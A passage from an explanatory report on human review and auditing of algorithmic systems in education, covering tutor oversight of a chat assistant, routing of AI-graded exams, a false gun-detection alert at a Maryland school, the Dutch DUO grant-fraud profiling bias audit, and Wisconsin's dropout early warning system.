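
Someone also has to review the sample every week. Faas and colleagues followed the eight tutors who oversaw the statistics assistant at Saarland University in Germany over a three-month lecture period. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week. At that minimum, they would have completed about 480 reviews in twelve weeks, while the 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. The tutors also held weekly tutorials and graded exercises.

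The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires. At the first workshop, after six weeks, tutors called the reviewing tiring and tedious. They had to read long conversations from start to finish, and many were alike. The workload was manageable, but one tutor called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. Several felt cut off from the students whose conversations they were reading.

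In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes to try to make the work better.

| Change | What it did | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control, and the work became more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation with a comment for the others to see | Created a sense of community; tutors had already been sharing conversations privately |
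| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted comments more often |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a mistake or misconception | Allowed more direct corrections, but students could not reply |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Did little for the workload; one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| New instructions for the assistant | Used the tutors' earlier feedback to make explanations shorter and hints less revealing | Tutors liked seeing an effect and wanted it to happen continuously |

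The tutors' ratings of their own mastery of the task rose between the two workshops for all but one tutor, whose rating stayed the same. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from eight people and about three weeks of use. Although the tutors praised peer sharing, their ratings of how connected the task made them feel to other people stayed level or fell for all but one. Faas and colleagues suspect that having some contact with colleagues made the tutors notice how little contact they had with students.

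The tutors still doubted whether their corrections mattered after all six changes. Seven of them raised this at the first workshop and all eight at the second. The assistant was updated only once all term, so a tutor could write a careful correction on Monday and see the assistant make the same mistake the following week.

The tutors also had no agreed standard for what counted as a mistake. One noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. A hint that gives away half of the solution, for example, might be too generous or just what a struggling student needs. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this problem and that someone, such as the teaching team, has to decide what the assistant should do and take responsibility for that decision. The sampling formula also depends on this decision, because the share of wrong outputs is undefined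 until someone defines "wrong".

The most popular change, letting tutors pick the conversations that interest them, means that they no longer read a random sample and so cannot infer how often the assistant makes errors. The conversations they find dull might contain more errors or fewer. As a compromise, each tutor could read three random conversations a week and choose the other two. Eight tutors would then have read more than 149 random conversations by the end of the seventh week, while still choosing some of what they read.

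The study examined the tutors' experience of the work. It did not measure what share of the assistant's mistakes they caught, which would have required planted errors or a second set of reviewers. Its findings do give a good reason to expect the share to fall over a term, since bored people who doubt that their work matters tend to read less carefully.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Reviewers seem to prefer checking cases chosen for a reason over checking everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 AI-graded answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about making sure that borderline cases got a fair grade, or about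 looking for points the AI tended to award unjustly. Some also liked to concentrate on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but this is a poor way to find errors.

A system can send an output to a person for checking because it is likely to be wrong or because an error there would do more harm. The second reason applies to marks near a grade boundary. If the pass mark is 10 out of 20, an error of one mark can fail a student on 10 but not a student on 12.

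*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, the 2026 study of handwritten university exams, recommends human review of every drawing and of papers near a grade boundary. In its trial, students needed 10 out of 20 to pass, 14 for a B and 17 for an A. The AI had instructions to flag any paper within two marks of these boundaries, which covered every total from 8 to 19. Mostly because of this rule, 46 of the 60 papers (76.7%) got at least one flag, so the rule could hardly have saved much reading.

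A narrower band might reduce the checking further. In the 20 papers that the study used to compare AI and human marks, the AI's total was usually between 0.7 marks below the lecturer's and 2 above. A student whose AI mark is just above a grade boundary is therefore much more likely to have the wrong grade than one just below. Flagging papers from 0.7 marks below each boundary to 2 above would cover about eight of the 20 marks on the scale instead of eleven. But on a separate set of 15 papers, the AI's totals were too high by an average of 1.18 marks in one run and 1.37 in another, so the narrower band would probably have missed some students with the wrong grade. An institution would need a larger comparison before relying on such a band.

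Running the same AI grader twice and sending any disagreements to a person can miss mistakes that both runs make. The AI graded those 15 papers twice, a week apart, and was too generous both times. No paper crossed a grade boundary between the runs, so this check would have revealed little.

It is simpler to route answers by type of question, for example by sending all drawings to the lecturer. This needs no confidence score, and she knows in advance how much work it will be. The AI and the lecturer gave the same mark on 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers but on only 11 of 20 drawings. When a drawing lost marks, the AI explained why correctly in 3 of 11 cases. The study also cites a calculus exam at ETH Zurich in which strict confidence thresholds brought the AI's marks closer to those of teaching assistants, but people had to grade about 70% of the items.

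The same idea can apply to test questions before any student sees them. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) proposes a traffic-light scheme for AI-written multiple-choice questions. A separate program, the classifier, predicts what kind of thinking a question requires, such as remembering a fact or analysing a problem, and gives a confidence score. A question is green if confidence is at least 90%, the AI has given a complete explanation and there are no warnings about bias. Green questions go straight into the question bank. A question is yellow if confidence is 60% to 89% or it has minor problems, and it goes to an instructor. A question is red if confidence is below 60% or it has a serious problem, and the system discards or rewrites it.

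In a trial with 500 computer science questions, 198 were rated green, 215 yellow and 87 red. Instructors reviewed 100 of the yellow questions, approving 38 unchanged, editing 41 and rejecting 21. Because they edited or rejected 62 of the 100, sending yellow questions to instructors was worthwhile.

The trial reports no human check of the green questions, so it is unknown whether they should have skipped review. One reason for doubt is that the confidence score concerns the kind of thinking a question requires, not whether its answer is right. The classifier might be quite sure that a question calls for analysis even if the question has two correct options, a fault reviewers found in one question.

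Instructors could answer much of this by checking a small random sample. If they read 60 green questions and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all green questions were faulty, provided that they can recognise faults. Reviews in the trial took about 64 seconds per question, so the check would take roughly an hour. Reviews took about 44 seconds with the AI's explanations and the classifier's evidence on screen, but it would be better to do the check without those aids. Yaacoub and colleagues count the faster reviews as a gain, but they do not report whether instructors who saw a persuasive explanation missed more faults.

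### A crisp packet and a cancelled alert

In alert review, the software runs unattended until it detects something, and a person then decides whether the alert is correct. Schools use it to monitor exams and, in some districts, to detect weapons. Baltimore County, Maryland, uses Omnilert, which searches images from thousands of school cameras for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School. He had been eating crisps with friends after football practice and had put the empty packet in his pocket.

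The Baltimore Banner reports that Omnilert's own monitoring team looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun and passed it to the school district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of what followed:

- **7:04 p.m.** The alert went out for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two district safety officials and a member of the county police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
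- **7:17 p.m.** The school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officers arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The police pointed guns at the student, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the crisp packet.

The district's reviewers reached the right answer within two minutes, after the vendor's team had got it wrong. One of the reviewers worked for the police department whose officers arrived 17 minutes later. But the alert had gone to 15 people at once, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education reported by The Baltimore Banner. Most of them were supposed to receive it only for information.

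The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to a video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as a separate text, which the inspector general found was easy to overlook while zooming in on a phone. The principal tried to reach safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

Under the district's written procedure, only a validated alert leads to a call to the police. In practice, the principal could also contact the school's officer, who could contact the precinct, without going through the reviewers. A principal who believes there is a gun outside her school and cannot reach the safety office has a strong reason to call the police.

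The district responded mainly with training and reminders, and told administrators to take their concerns directly to senior safety or school officials. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had received the original training, because the district provided no attendance records. The report recommended training twice a year, having everyone view alerts in the same app, and reviewing how many people receive them.

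Sending alerts to fewer people seems the most reliable of these options, since it doesn't depend on a frightened person remembering a procedure. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police. Its safety director told the Banner that the district had had no false positives. The drawback is that a principal would learn of a real gun a minute or two later. If a district thinks that delay is too dangerous, it can still alert the principal at once, as long as the cancellation replaces the image on her screen instead of arriving as another message.

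Even with better messaging, a reviewer's accuracy would not show whether she examines the alerts. Omnilert had sent Baltimore County staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be right more than 99% of the time, but she would also cancel the few that needed a police call. The district can test its reviewers' attention with staged alerts, much as a school can plant wrong marks. Reviewers also can't learn from alerts about the guns that the software misses, and they would have to compare groups of students to tell whether it flags some more often than others.

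A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that students had to move while officers searched the building, and that the officers found no weapon.

A reviewer's judgement protects a student only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The Lowell teacher had an official way to raise doubts with the state and its contractor, and the contractor rescored the essays. The Saarland tutors' corrections rarely reached anyone who could act on them. At Kenwood, a reviewer had judged the alert correctly 11 minutes before the principal reported it, but the principal had not seen that judgement.

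An institution should settle in advance whose decision is final, who must see it before acting, and what happens if the reviewer cannot be reached. In exam monitoring, for example, a flag that the invigilator dismisses should disappear from the lecturer's screen, or the lecturer may open a misconduct case over it a week later. When a tutor proposes a correction to a chat assistant, someone should accept or reject it by a set deadline and tell the tutor the result.

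A drill can show whether a cancellation reaches everyone who received the original alert. A school district could send a test alert, labelled as a drill, cancel it two minutes later, and then ask all 15 recipients whether it is still active. If even one says yes, the district has found the problem without involving a student.

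## How does an audit find bias?

A bias audit counts how many of the students selected for review belong to each group. This can reveal a pattern that someone reviewing cases one at a time could miss, even if they judge each case sensibly. The best-documented example in education concerns DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a simple risk score to help choose which students to investigate for fraud. Although people made every final choice, students with a non-European migration background were still far more likely than other students to get a home visit from an inspector.

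### The score and the people who used it

Dutch students get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. For vocational students in 2024, the difference was about €206 a month. Some students claim the larger grant while living at home, so DUO checks addresses.

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the scoring rules in full:

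risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students received between 5 and 120 points for age and distance combined, with the most going to the youngest students living closest to their parents. The adjustment added at most 30 points for certain mismatches between the ages in official records.

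With no adjustment, two 21-year-olds who each lived seven kilometres from their parents would both start with 55 points. The one at the lowest vocational levels would end up with 66, and the one at university with 44. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, so only the vocational student would be high risk, purely because of the type of course.

According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, DUO staff then went through the students, concentrating on those with higher scores, and picked some for a home visit. They looked for students who lived with relatives or close to their parents, or who shared a small home with many people. They passed over students who lived alone, as a couple or in student housing. The staff were in the loop, because they chose every student who got a visit through this process.

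Private contractors then arrived unannounced. They could ask a student to open cupboards or show clothes and toiletries, and if nobody was home they could question the neighbours. DUO only had to show that the student plausibly did not live at the registered address, not that she lived with her parents. It could then reclaim about €2,000 for each year and add a fine.

Maureen, a student in Rotterdam, lived with her grandmother. Inspectors came five days before she left for an internship in Curaçao, when her packed suitcases were already at her mother's house. They found few of her belongings, and DUO decided she was abusing the grant. It did not ask for her side first, which was standard procedure at the time.

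According to Amnesty International, DUO's own employees and students' lawyers raised concerns between 2010 and 2023, and DUO did not investigate them properly. It also never evaluated the contractors' work. Holstege and colleagues are therefore a little generous to DUO when they say the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years.

Even a conscientious employee would have had trouble seeing the whole pattern. Each choice of whom to visit had a plausible reason, such as that the student lived two streets from her parents, and DUO had no data on students' origins to compare. The visits also seemed to confirm the choices, because a group that is checked more often produces more findings.

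In June 2023, journalists asked 32 lawyers about the students they had represented against DUO. Of these 376 students, 367 had a migration background. This was weak evidence about DUO's choices, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest, but it justified a proper count. The education minister stopped DUO from using the score and told it to pick students at random.

### From a suspicion to a measurement

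The consultancy PwC first tried to measure bias using neighbourhood data. It found that DUO visited more students in areas where many residents had a migration background, but it did not know the students' own backgrounds. DUO then asked Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, to measure it directly. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (Algorithm Audit, 2024) reports the results.

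Algorithm Audit first split the process into stages: everyone who received the grant, the risk score, the choice by staff, the outcome of the visit and any objection by the student. Measuring only the final outcome would have revealed a problem but not the stage where it arose.

The next step was to get data on origin without giving anyone a list of students' backgrounds. DUO sent its records to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which already had records of where students and their parents were born. The office returned only counts, such as the number of vocational students aged 19 or 20 who lived within a kilometre of their parents and had a non-European background. It rounded every count to the nearest ten and withheld results for the smallest groups. Algorithm Audit asked for counts on 1,401 groups of students.

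"Non-European migration background" meant that a student, or at least one parent, was born outside Europe. Students whose grandparents had migrated counted as Dutch, so the audit could not detect bias against them.

Algorithm Audit then compared how often each group reached each stage. The main comparison included every student who had the grant on 1 February in 2014 (248,649 students) and in 2019 (50,233), so it had no sampling error. The two years need separate analysis because by 2019 most university students could no longer get the grant.

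The table shows how many times as likely each event was for students with a non-European background as for students of Dutch origin.

| Event | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The score labels the student high risk | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Staff select the student for a check | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Staff select the student, among those labelled high risk | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Staff select the student, among those labelled low risk | 1.8 | 4.2 |

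The 4.2 in the last row is shaky, because staff selected only about 60 low-risk students in 2019.

### How much bias came from the score, and how much from staff

The 6.2 for 2014 includes the effect of the score, since staff concentrated on students with high scores. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how large that effect was. If staff had picked the same number of students from each of the high-risk, low-risk and unknown-risk categories, but at random within each, they would have picked students with a non-European background about 1.7 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Even if every high-risk pick had come from the top band of scores, the figure would have been only a little over 2. Most of the disparity therefore arose when staff chose students from the list.

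The human step made the score's bias worse. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but this is weak evidence that they weren't, because it did not investigate how the bias in this step arose. The written instructions alone could have caused it, since they counted distance from the parents again after the score had already used it. Skipping student housing probably also favoured students of Dutch origin, because students from ethnic minorities have more trouble getting a room where the existing tenants choose who moves in.

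The bias in the score came from proxies. In 2014, 63.3% of grant recipients at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. Students living close to their parents were also more likely to have a non-European background. Age only partly offset the bias from education level and distance to parents. Students with a non-European background tended to be older, and the score gave older students fewer points.

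The score had not become fair by 2019, although the 0.9 for that year suggests it had. If DUO did not know where a student's parents lived, it gave the student a score of zero and put them in the "unknown" category. This was common among refugees and other students born outside Europe, and in 2019 it pulled down the average for the whole non-European group. Among students who got an actual score that year, about 48% of those with a non-European background were classed as high risk, compared with about 34% of everyone else. An audit should therefore report how many people a system could not score, and give results with and without them.

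At the last stage of the process, DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin. But in 2014, 85.2% of the students who objected had a non-European background, so handling objections equally did little to correct the unequal treatment that had led to them.

The government had apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, two months before these figures came out. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* quotes the minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, telling parliament that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought". DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO had no valid legal basis for processing the data this way.

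In November 2024 the government announced that it would reverse all decisions based on the profiling and compensate the students. The plan set aside €61 million. Journalists had reported that DUO accused almost 10,000 students over a decade, so an equal split would give each roughly €6,000. The money cannot make up for what some of them lost. One former student, Ghizlan, told Amnesty International that an apology would not give her back her years.

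### Three ways to measure fairness

The figures above compare selection rates. A system has equal selection rates if it picks the same share of each group, whether or not the picks are right. The other common measures concern its mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of people without the problem whom the system flags. The false negative rate is the share of people with the problem whom it misses.

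A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an early warning system predicts dropouts in two groups of 1,000 students.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who will drop out | 100 | 300 |
| Students flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged students who will drop out | 80 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 120 of 900 (13%) | 50 of 700 (7%) |
| False negative rate | 20 of 100 (20%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

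The selection rates are equal, so the system passes the first test. But it misses half of the future dropouts in group B and only a fifth of those in group A. If flagged students get extra help, future dropouts in group B are less likely to receive it.

The university could try to give group B the same error rates as group A. The system would then flag 240 of the 300 future dropouts in group B and about 93 of the other 700 students, which is a third of the group. The error rates would now match, but the selection rates would be 20% and 33%. The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. If b is the share of a group that has the problem, then

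selection rate = b × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − b) × false positive rate

If b, the share of people who have the problem, differs between two groups and their error rates are the same, their selection rates must differ. The only exception is a useless system that flags people with and without the problem equally often.

An auditor therefore has to decide which errors matter most, and this should depend on what happens to a flagged student. If flagged students are offered help, the worst mistake is usually to miss someone who needs it, though a false alarm can also do harm if it leads teachers to expect less of the student. Racial differences in the errors of Wisconsin's dropout predictions raise both concerns. If a flag leads to a fraud investigation, the worst mistake is to send investigators to visit an innocent student.

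Holstege and colleagues chose equal selection rates as the test of DUO's score. Their legal reason was that indirect discrimination concerns the effect of a neutral-looking rule on a protected group. (The US government has recently withdrawn rules against this kind of effect, known there as disparate impact.) Their practical reason was that the only outcomes available for 2014 were DUO's own findings on the 3,179 students whom staff had selected.

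Algorithm Audit's closest approximation to a false positive rate was the chance of a visit that found no misuse. In 2014 this was 3.0 times as high for students with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit could not measure false negatives, because nobody knows how many students misused the grant and never had a visit.

By the published counts in the same data, about 60% of the 2014 visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in the first group mostly to excessive checking. More checking explains the larger number of findings but not the larger share of visits that led to one, which is a difficulty for critics of DUO.

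Misuse may really have been more common among the students DUO picked from this group, or the inspectors and DUO may have needed less evidence to be convinced of it. The standard of proof was low enough to catch Maureen, and about one in five students who objected won. DUO visited some randomly chosen students, which could have helped settle the question, but too few to compare the groups. An auditor should be very reluctant to treat an agency's past decisions as correct when they are part of what she is auditing.

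Even a real difference would not have settled the legal question, because under EU law a rule that puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage can be justified if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary for it. DUO had little evidence that its score was appropriate or necessary. Amnesty International reports that the score's designers relied on experience and "common sense", and that the ministry judged the score by a 2011 pilot in which 41% of the selected students were misusing the grant. The minister did not compare that figure with the results of random checks.

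### The data an auditor may not have

DUO did not record students' ethnicity, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes it hard for an institution to start, because it restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including data on ethnicity, religion and health. The limits protect students, who could be seriously harmed if a list of their ethnic origins were misused, but an agency without such data can discriminate for a decade and still truthfully say that it never looked at anyone's origin.

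The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act contains an exception that lets the provider of a high-risk AI system use sensitive data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, such as anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Holstege and colleagues note that lawyers are still unsure how this exception fits with the GDPR. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so an institution should check the current text before relying on the exception.

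The exception also might not have helped DUO. Amnesty International says it is unclear whether a fixed scoring rule like DUO's counts as an "AI system" under the Act. If it does not, an agency could have more freedom to test a complicated model for bias than to test a simple fixed rule.

Going through the statistics office avoids much of this, because the institution never sees anyone's background. This works well for a national agency, but a single school will often have too few students in each group. If a system flags 3 of a school's 12 refugee students, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%. Schools that use the same product would have to pool their results.

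### Searching for bias without demographic data

Holstege and colleagues tested what an auditor could find without data on origin. They used hierarchical bias-aware clustering, which groups students by their characteristics and looks for groups that the system treats differently. They left out the 34,050 students in the "unknown" category for 2014, leaving 214,599.

The method starts with all students in one cluster. Each student has a 1 if the score labelled them high risk and a 0 if not. The program takes the cluster where these values vary most and splits it in two, grouping students with similar education, age and distance. It keeps the split if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has a high-risk rate no lower than that of the cluster it came from. It repeats this until no acceptable split remains.

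A program that searches for differences will find some by chance. To guard against this, the researchers formed the clusters using 80% of the students, then assigned the other 20% (42,920 students) to those clusters and checked whether the differences were still there. In simulations with no real bias, differences that appeared in the first set of data vanished in the second.

Testing several clusters also raises the risk of a false alarm. With three independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 14%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the three tests uses a threshold of about 1.7%. With this stricter threshold, the audit will miss more of the real but small differences. That hardly mattered with so many students, but it could in a single university.

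The program found three clusters. The researchers then used the counts from Statistics Netherlands to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background.

| Students in cluster | Typical members | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | University students, typically living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | Often in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
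| 35,042 | More often in vocational education and living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk labels also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. The researchers take this as evidence that the method can identify the right people when data on origin are missing.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the score was calculated from education, age and distance, and the program formed its clusters from the same three characteristics. Any score based on them would produce different rates across the clusters, whether or not it was fair. The paper's simulations show a version of this problem, in which a standard test indicates bias in a model's predictions even though the true outcomes are the same in every cluster. A significant result here mostly confirms that the score distinguishes between students, as it was designed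 to do.

The method also missed a lot. The high-risk cluster contained only about a third of the scored students with a non-European background, and the middle cluster contained about half. Because the researchers applied the method to the score, it could not detect the larger bias that staff added afterwards.

The result describes who bears the burden, and people have to decide what it means. Someone who knows Dutch schools would probably recognise vocational students living near their parents as a group that includes many children of migrants. A lawyer would ask whether the education factor was necessary, and a fraud specialist would ask whether it helped to find fraud. Holstege and colleagues say that the tool cannot establish discrimination and is a starting point for experts. Several of them work for Algorithm Audit, which offers the tool, so a test by outsiders on a different system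 would be welcome.

### Changing only the name

Comparing rates works when a system gives each student a score or a yes or no. A chat assistant that writes feedback or drafts a behaviour plan produces text, and every request is different. To test one for bias, an auditor can send it pairs of requests that differ only in the student's name or stated background. Knox wants every classroom AI product to pass this kind of test before a district buys it.

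Suppose a district wants to test a tool that suggests how to respond to a disruptive pupil. The auditor writes 500 realistic descriptions and submits each one twice, once with a name common among white families and once with a name common among Black families. Reviewers who cannot see the names then record whether each plan recommends removing the pupil from class. In 410 pairs, both plans give the same recommendation on removal. In 60 pairs, only the plan for the pupil with the Black-sounding name recommends it, and in the remaining 30, only the plan for the pupil with the white-sounding name does.

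If the name made no difference, the 90 disagreements would split about evenly. A split as uneven as 60 to 30 would happen by chance roughly once in 500 tests, so the auditor has good evidence of bias. A teacher who used the tool for one pupil would see only one plan, which might look reasonable.

Language models often give different answers to the same request, so the auditor should also submit some descriptions twice with the same name to see how much the plans vary when nothing has changed. She needs to use many names, because a single name can suggest a social class or an age as well as an ethnic group.

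Some differences are appropriate. If a request mentions that a pupil arrived in the country last month, the pupil may need simpler vocabulary but probably not easier mathematics. Teachers should decide which differences are acceptable before they see the results.

The test can find a system that reacts to a name, but it often misses proxies. DUO's score would have passed, because changing a student's origin while keeping the same course, age and address leaves the score unchanged. An AI essay grader can have a similar problem if it marks down phrasing that is common among pupils still learning the language. The auditor cannot change the phrasing without changing the essay, so she has to compare the grader's marks with those of experienced teachers, separately for each group.

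### Stop profiling or audit it?

In its interim report of May 2026, the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism called on the government to end current data-driven profiling and limit any further use, according to an interview with Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the work, in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). The commission's final report repeats the advice for public services and names DUO as an example, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. Amnesty International takes the slightly softer position of "prohibited, unless", under which an agency may profile people only if it can guarantee that it will not discriminate.

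The best argument against a ban is that profiling found far more misuse per check. In random checks in 2014 and 2017, DUO found misuse by just under 4% of students. Among the students it selected in 2014 with the help of the score, the figure was about 39%. Some of those findings were surely wrong, but the gap is too large for errors to explain all of it. To reach the same 1,240 findings through random visits, DUO would have had to inspect the homes of about 34,000 students, most of them innocent, instead of about 3,200.

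On this view, the answer is to keep profiling but audit it. An auditor could have removed the education factor, recalculated the scores in an afternoon, and checked how much the disparity shrank and whether the scores detected less fraud. Human judgement is harder to test this way, because an auditor can't make a staff member forget one factor and then decide the same cases again.

But DUO could have commissioned such an audit in any year from 2012, and it did so only after journalists had exposed the problem. An audit that late serves mainly to work out what the agency owes. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the agency, as Amnesty International proposes and as Green does for human oversight in general. Under that rule, DUO would have had to show that the score was fair before using it, and again every year.

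For grant fraud, random selection seems the better default. The sums are modest, the visits are intrusive, and DUO can reduce the number of visits by letting students send in proof of address first, which it has tried in a pilot. But banning only algorithms would be a mistake, because it could leave in place the checklist that staff used, and the staff's choices added more bias than the score did. The argument for a ban is weaker when a system is used to offer help. A university that switches off a biased early warning system may leave the students it did identify without that help, so it should first try to correct the bias.

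Any agency that uses a risk profile should also visit some students at random, because only random visits can show what the profile misses. If the misuse rate is 3% in one group and 6% in another, about 750 random visits to each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DUO made 24,000 home visits between 2012 and 2022, so it could have used 1,500 of them to test its suspicions.

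## How does an audit find that a system does not help?

A system can pass every test for bias and still fail to help students. A benefit audit therefore has to check whether the system's predictions are accurate, whether acting on them improves student outcomes, and whether a cheaper method would work as well. Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, and people often mistake it for benefit.

Researchers have studied all three for Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). The state's Department of Public Instruction launched it in 2012 to estimate each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The score runs from 0 to 100 and draws on more than 40 characteristics, including attendance, test scores, race and family income. Staff saw each student's name labelled green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk. School counsellors mainly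 used the labels to decide which new ninth graders to look at first.

### Good predictions and many false alarms

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the students labelled low risk did, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labelled high risk. The system gave a student who graduated on time a better score than one who did not about 80% of the time.

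It still missed many students. Each year about 11% of students got the high-risk label and 6% the moderate one. At these rates, about 68 of every 1,000 students would not graduate on time: 33 from the high-risk group, 10 from the moderate group and 25 from the low-risk group. A counsellor who saw only the high-risk students would miss about half of those who needed help.

According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. This is much the same finding as the 70% graduation rate in the high-risk group. It makes the model look a little worse than it was, because the label only meant that a student's estimated chance of graduating was below 78.5%, even after adding a margin of error. But a teacher who sees a name in red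 could easily take it as a prediction of failure.

### More accurate for non-White students, and more often wrong

The Markup also found that DEWS was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, while Perdomo and colleagues found that its predictions were more accurate for non-White students. Both findings can be true because accuracy can be measured in more than one way.

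Perdomo and colleagues compared scores with actual graduation rates. White students with a graduation rate of 80% had scores of about 35, while non-White students with the same rate had scores of about 60. Both scores were too low, but the one for non-White students was closer to 80. The Markup's finding makes most sense as a false positive rate, the share of eventual graduates whom the system labelled high risk. The table uses those two scores with invented numbers of students.

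| | White students | Non-White students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 400 |
| Score of those labelled high risk | 35 | 60 |
| Share of them who graduate on time | 80% | 80% |
| All students who graduate on time | 960 | 870 |
| Graduates labelled high risk | 40 (4%) | 320 (37%) |

The scores in the second column are closer to the truth, yet a non-White student who will graduate is about nine times as likely to get a red label. More non-White students fall below the cut-off, and most students below it graduate.

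The same scores could also make non-White students wait longer for help. If a counsellor starts with the lowest scores, she sees White students who score 35 before non-White students who score 60, although both groups face the same risk. Non-White students could then get less help while bearing more of the stigma. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether DEWS had widened the gaps in graduation. The Markup reports that the state had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair.

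The harm depends on what staff did with the labels, and staff had little guidance. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" Sara Croney, a district superintendent, told The Markup. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a programme that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. The department's guide for schools did not mention that the score included race, gender and eligibility for free or cheaper school lunches, so a counsellor who also considered a student's poverty would have counted it twice without knowing.

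### Did a high-risk label help anyone?

Comparing students labeled at risk with other students would make almost any system look harmful, because the labeled students were already less likely to graduate. Other simple comparisons make a system look better than it is. Purdue University reported better retention among students in courses that used Course Signals, an early warning system it piloted in 2007. As *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) recounts, critics pointed out that students who stayed at Purdue longer had time to take more of those courses. Some of the apparent benefit would therefore have been there even if the software had done nothing.

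Perdomo and colleagues avoided this problem with a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just above and just below the cut-off. DEWS added a margin of error, usually about 3 points, to each score and labelled the student high risk if the total was below 78.5. With a 3-point margin, a student with a score of 75.4 got the high-risk label and one with 75.6 got the moderate label. Two such students are nearly identical, and which label each gets is close to chance. If graduation rates jump at exactly that point, the likely cause is the label and whatever the school did in response.

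The researchers studied 1,888 students within about one point of the cut-off, all from districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. At the cut-off between low and moderate risk, the estimated gain was 2 points, and the interval also included zero.

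A real gain of 5 points would be impressive, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The Markup overstated the study's result when it summarised it as finding that DEWS had no effect on students labelled high risk. The study could not rule out a large benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

Even with most of a decade's data, the study had too few students near the cut-off to be conclusive. Judging by the width of the interval, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 10 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points as reliably would have required nearly four times as many students near the cut-off.

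The method also does not measure the effect on students far from the cut-off, such as one with a score of 30. Schools could set their own cut-off, and any that did would have blurred the jump at the official one. If counsellors have a fixed number of hours, a student just below the cut-off may get help that would otherwise have gone to a student just above it. The gap between them then includes one student's gain and the other's loss, so the benefit looks larger than it is.

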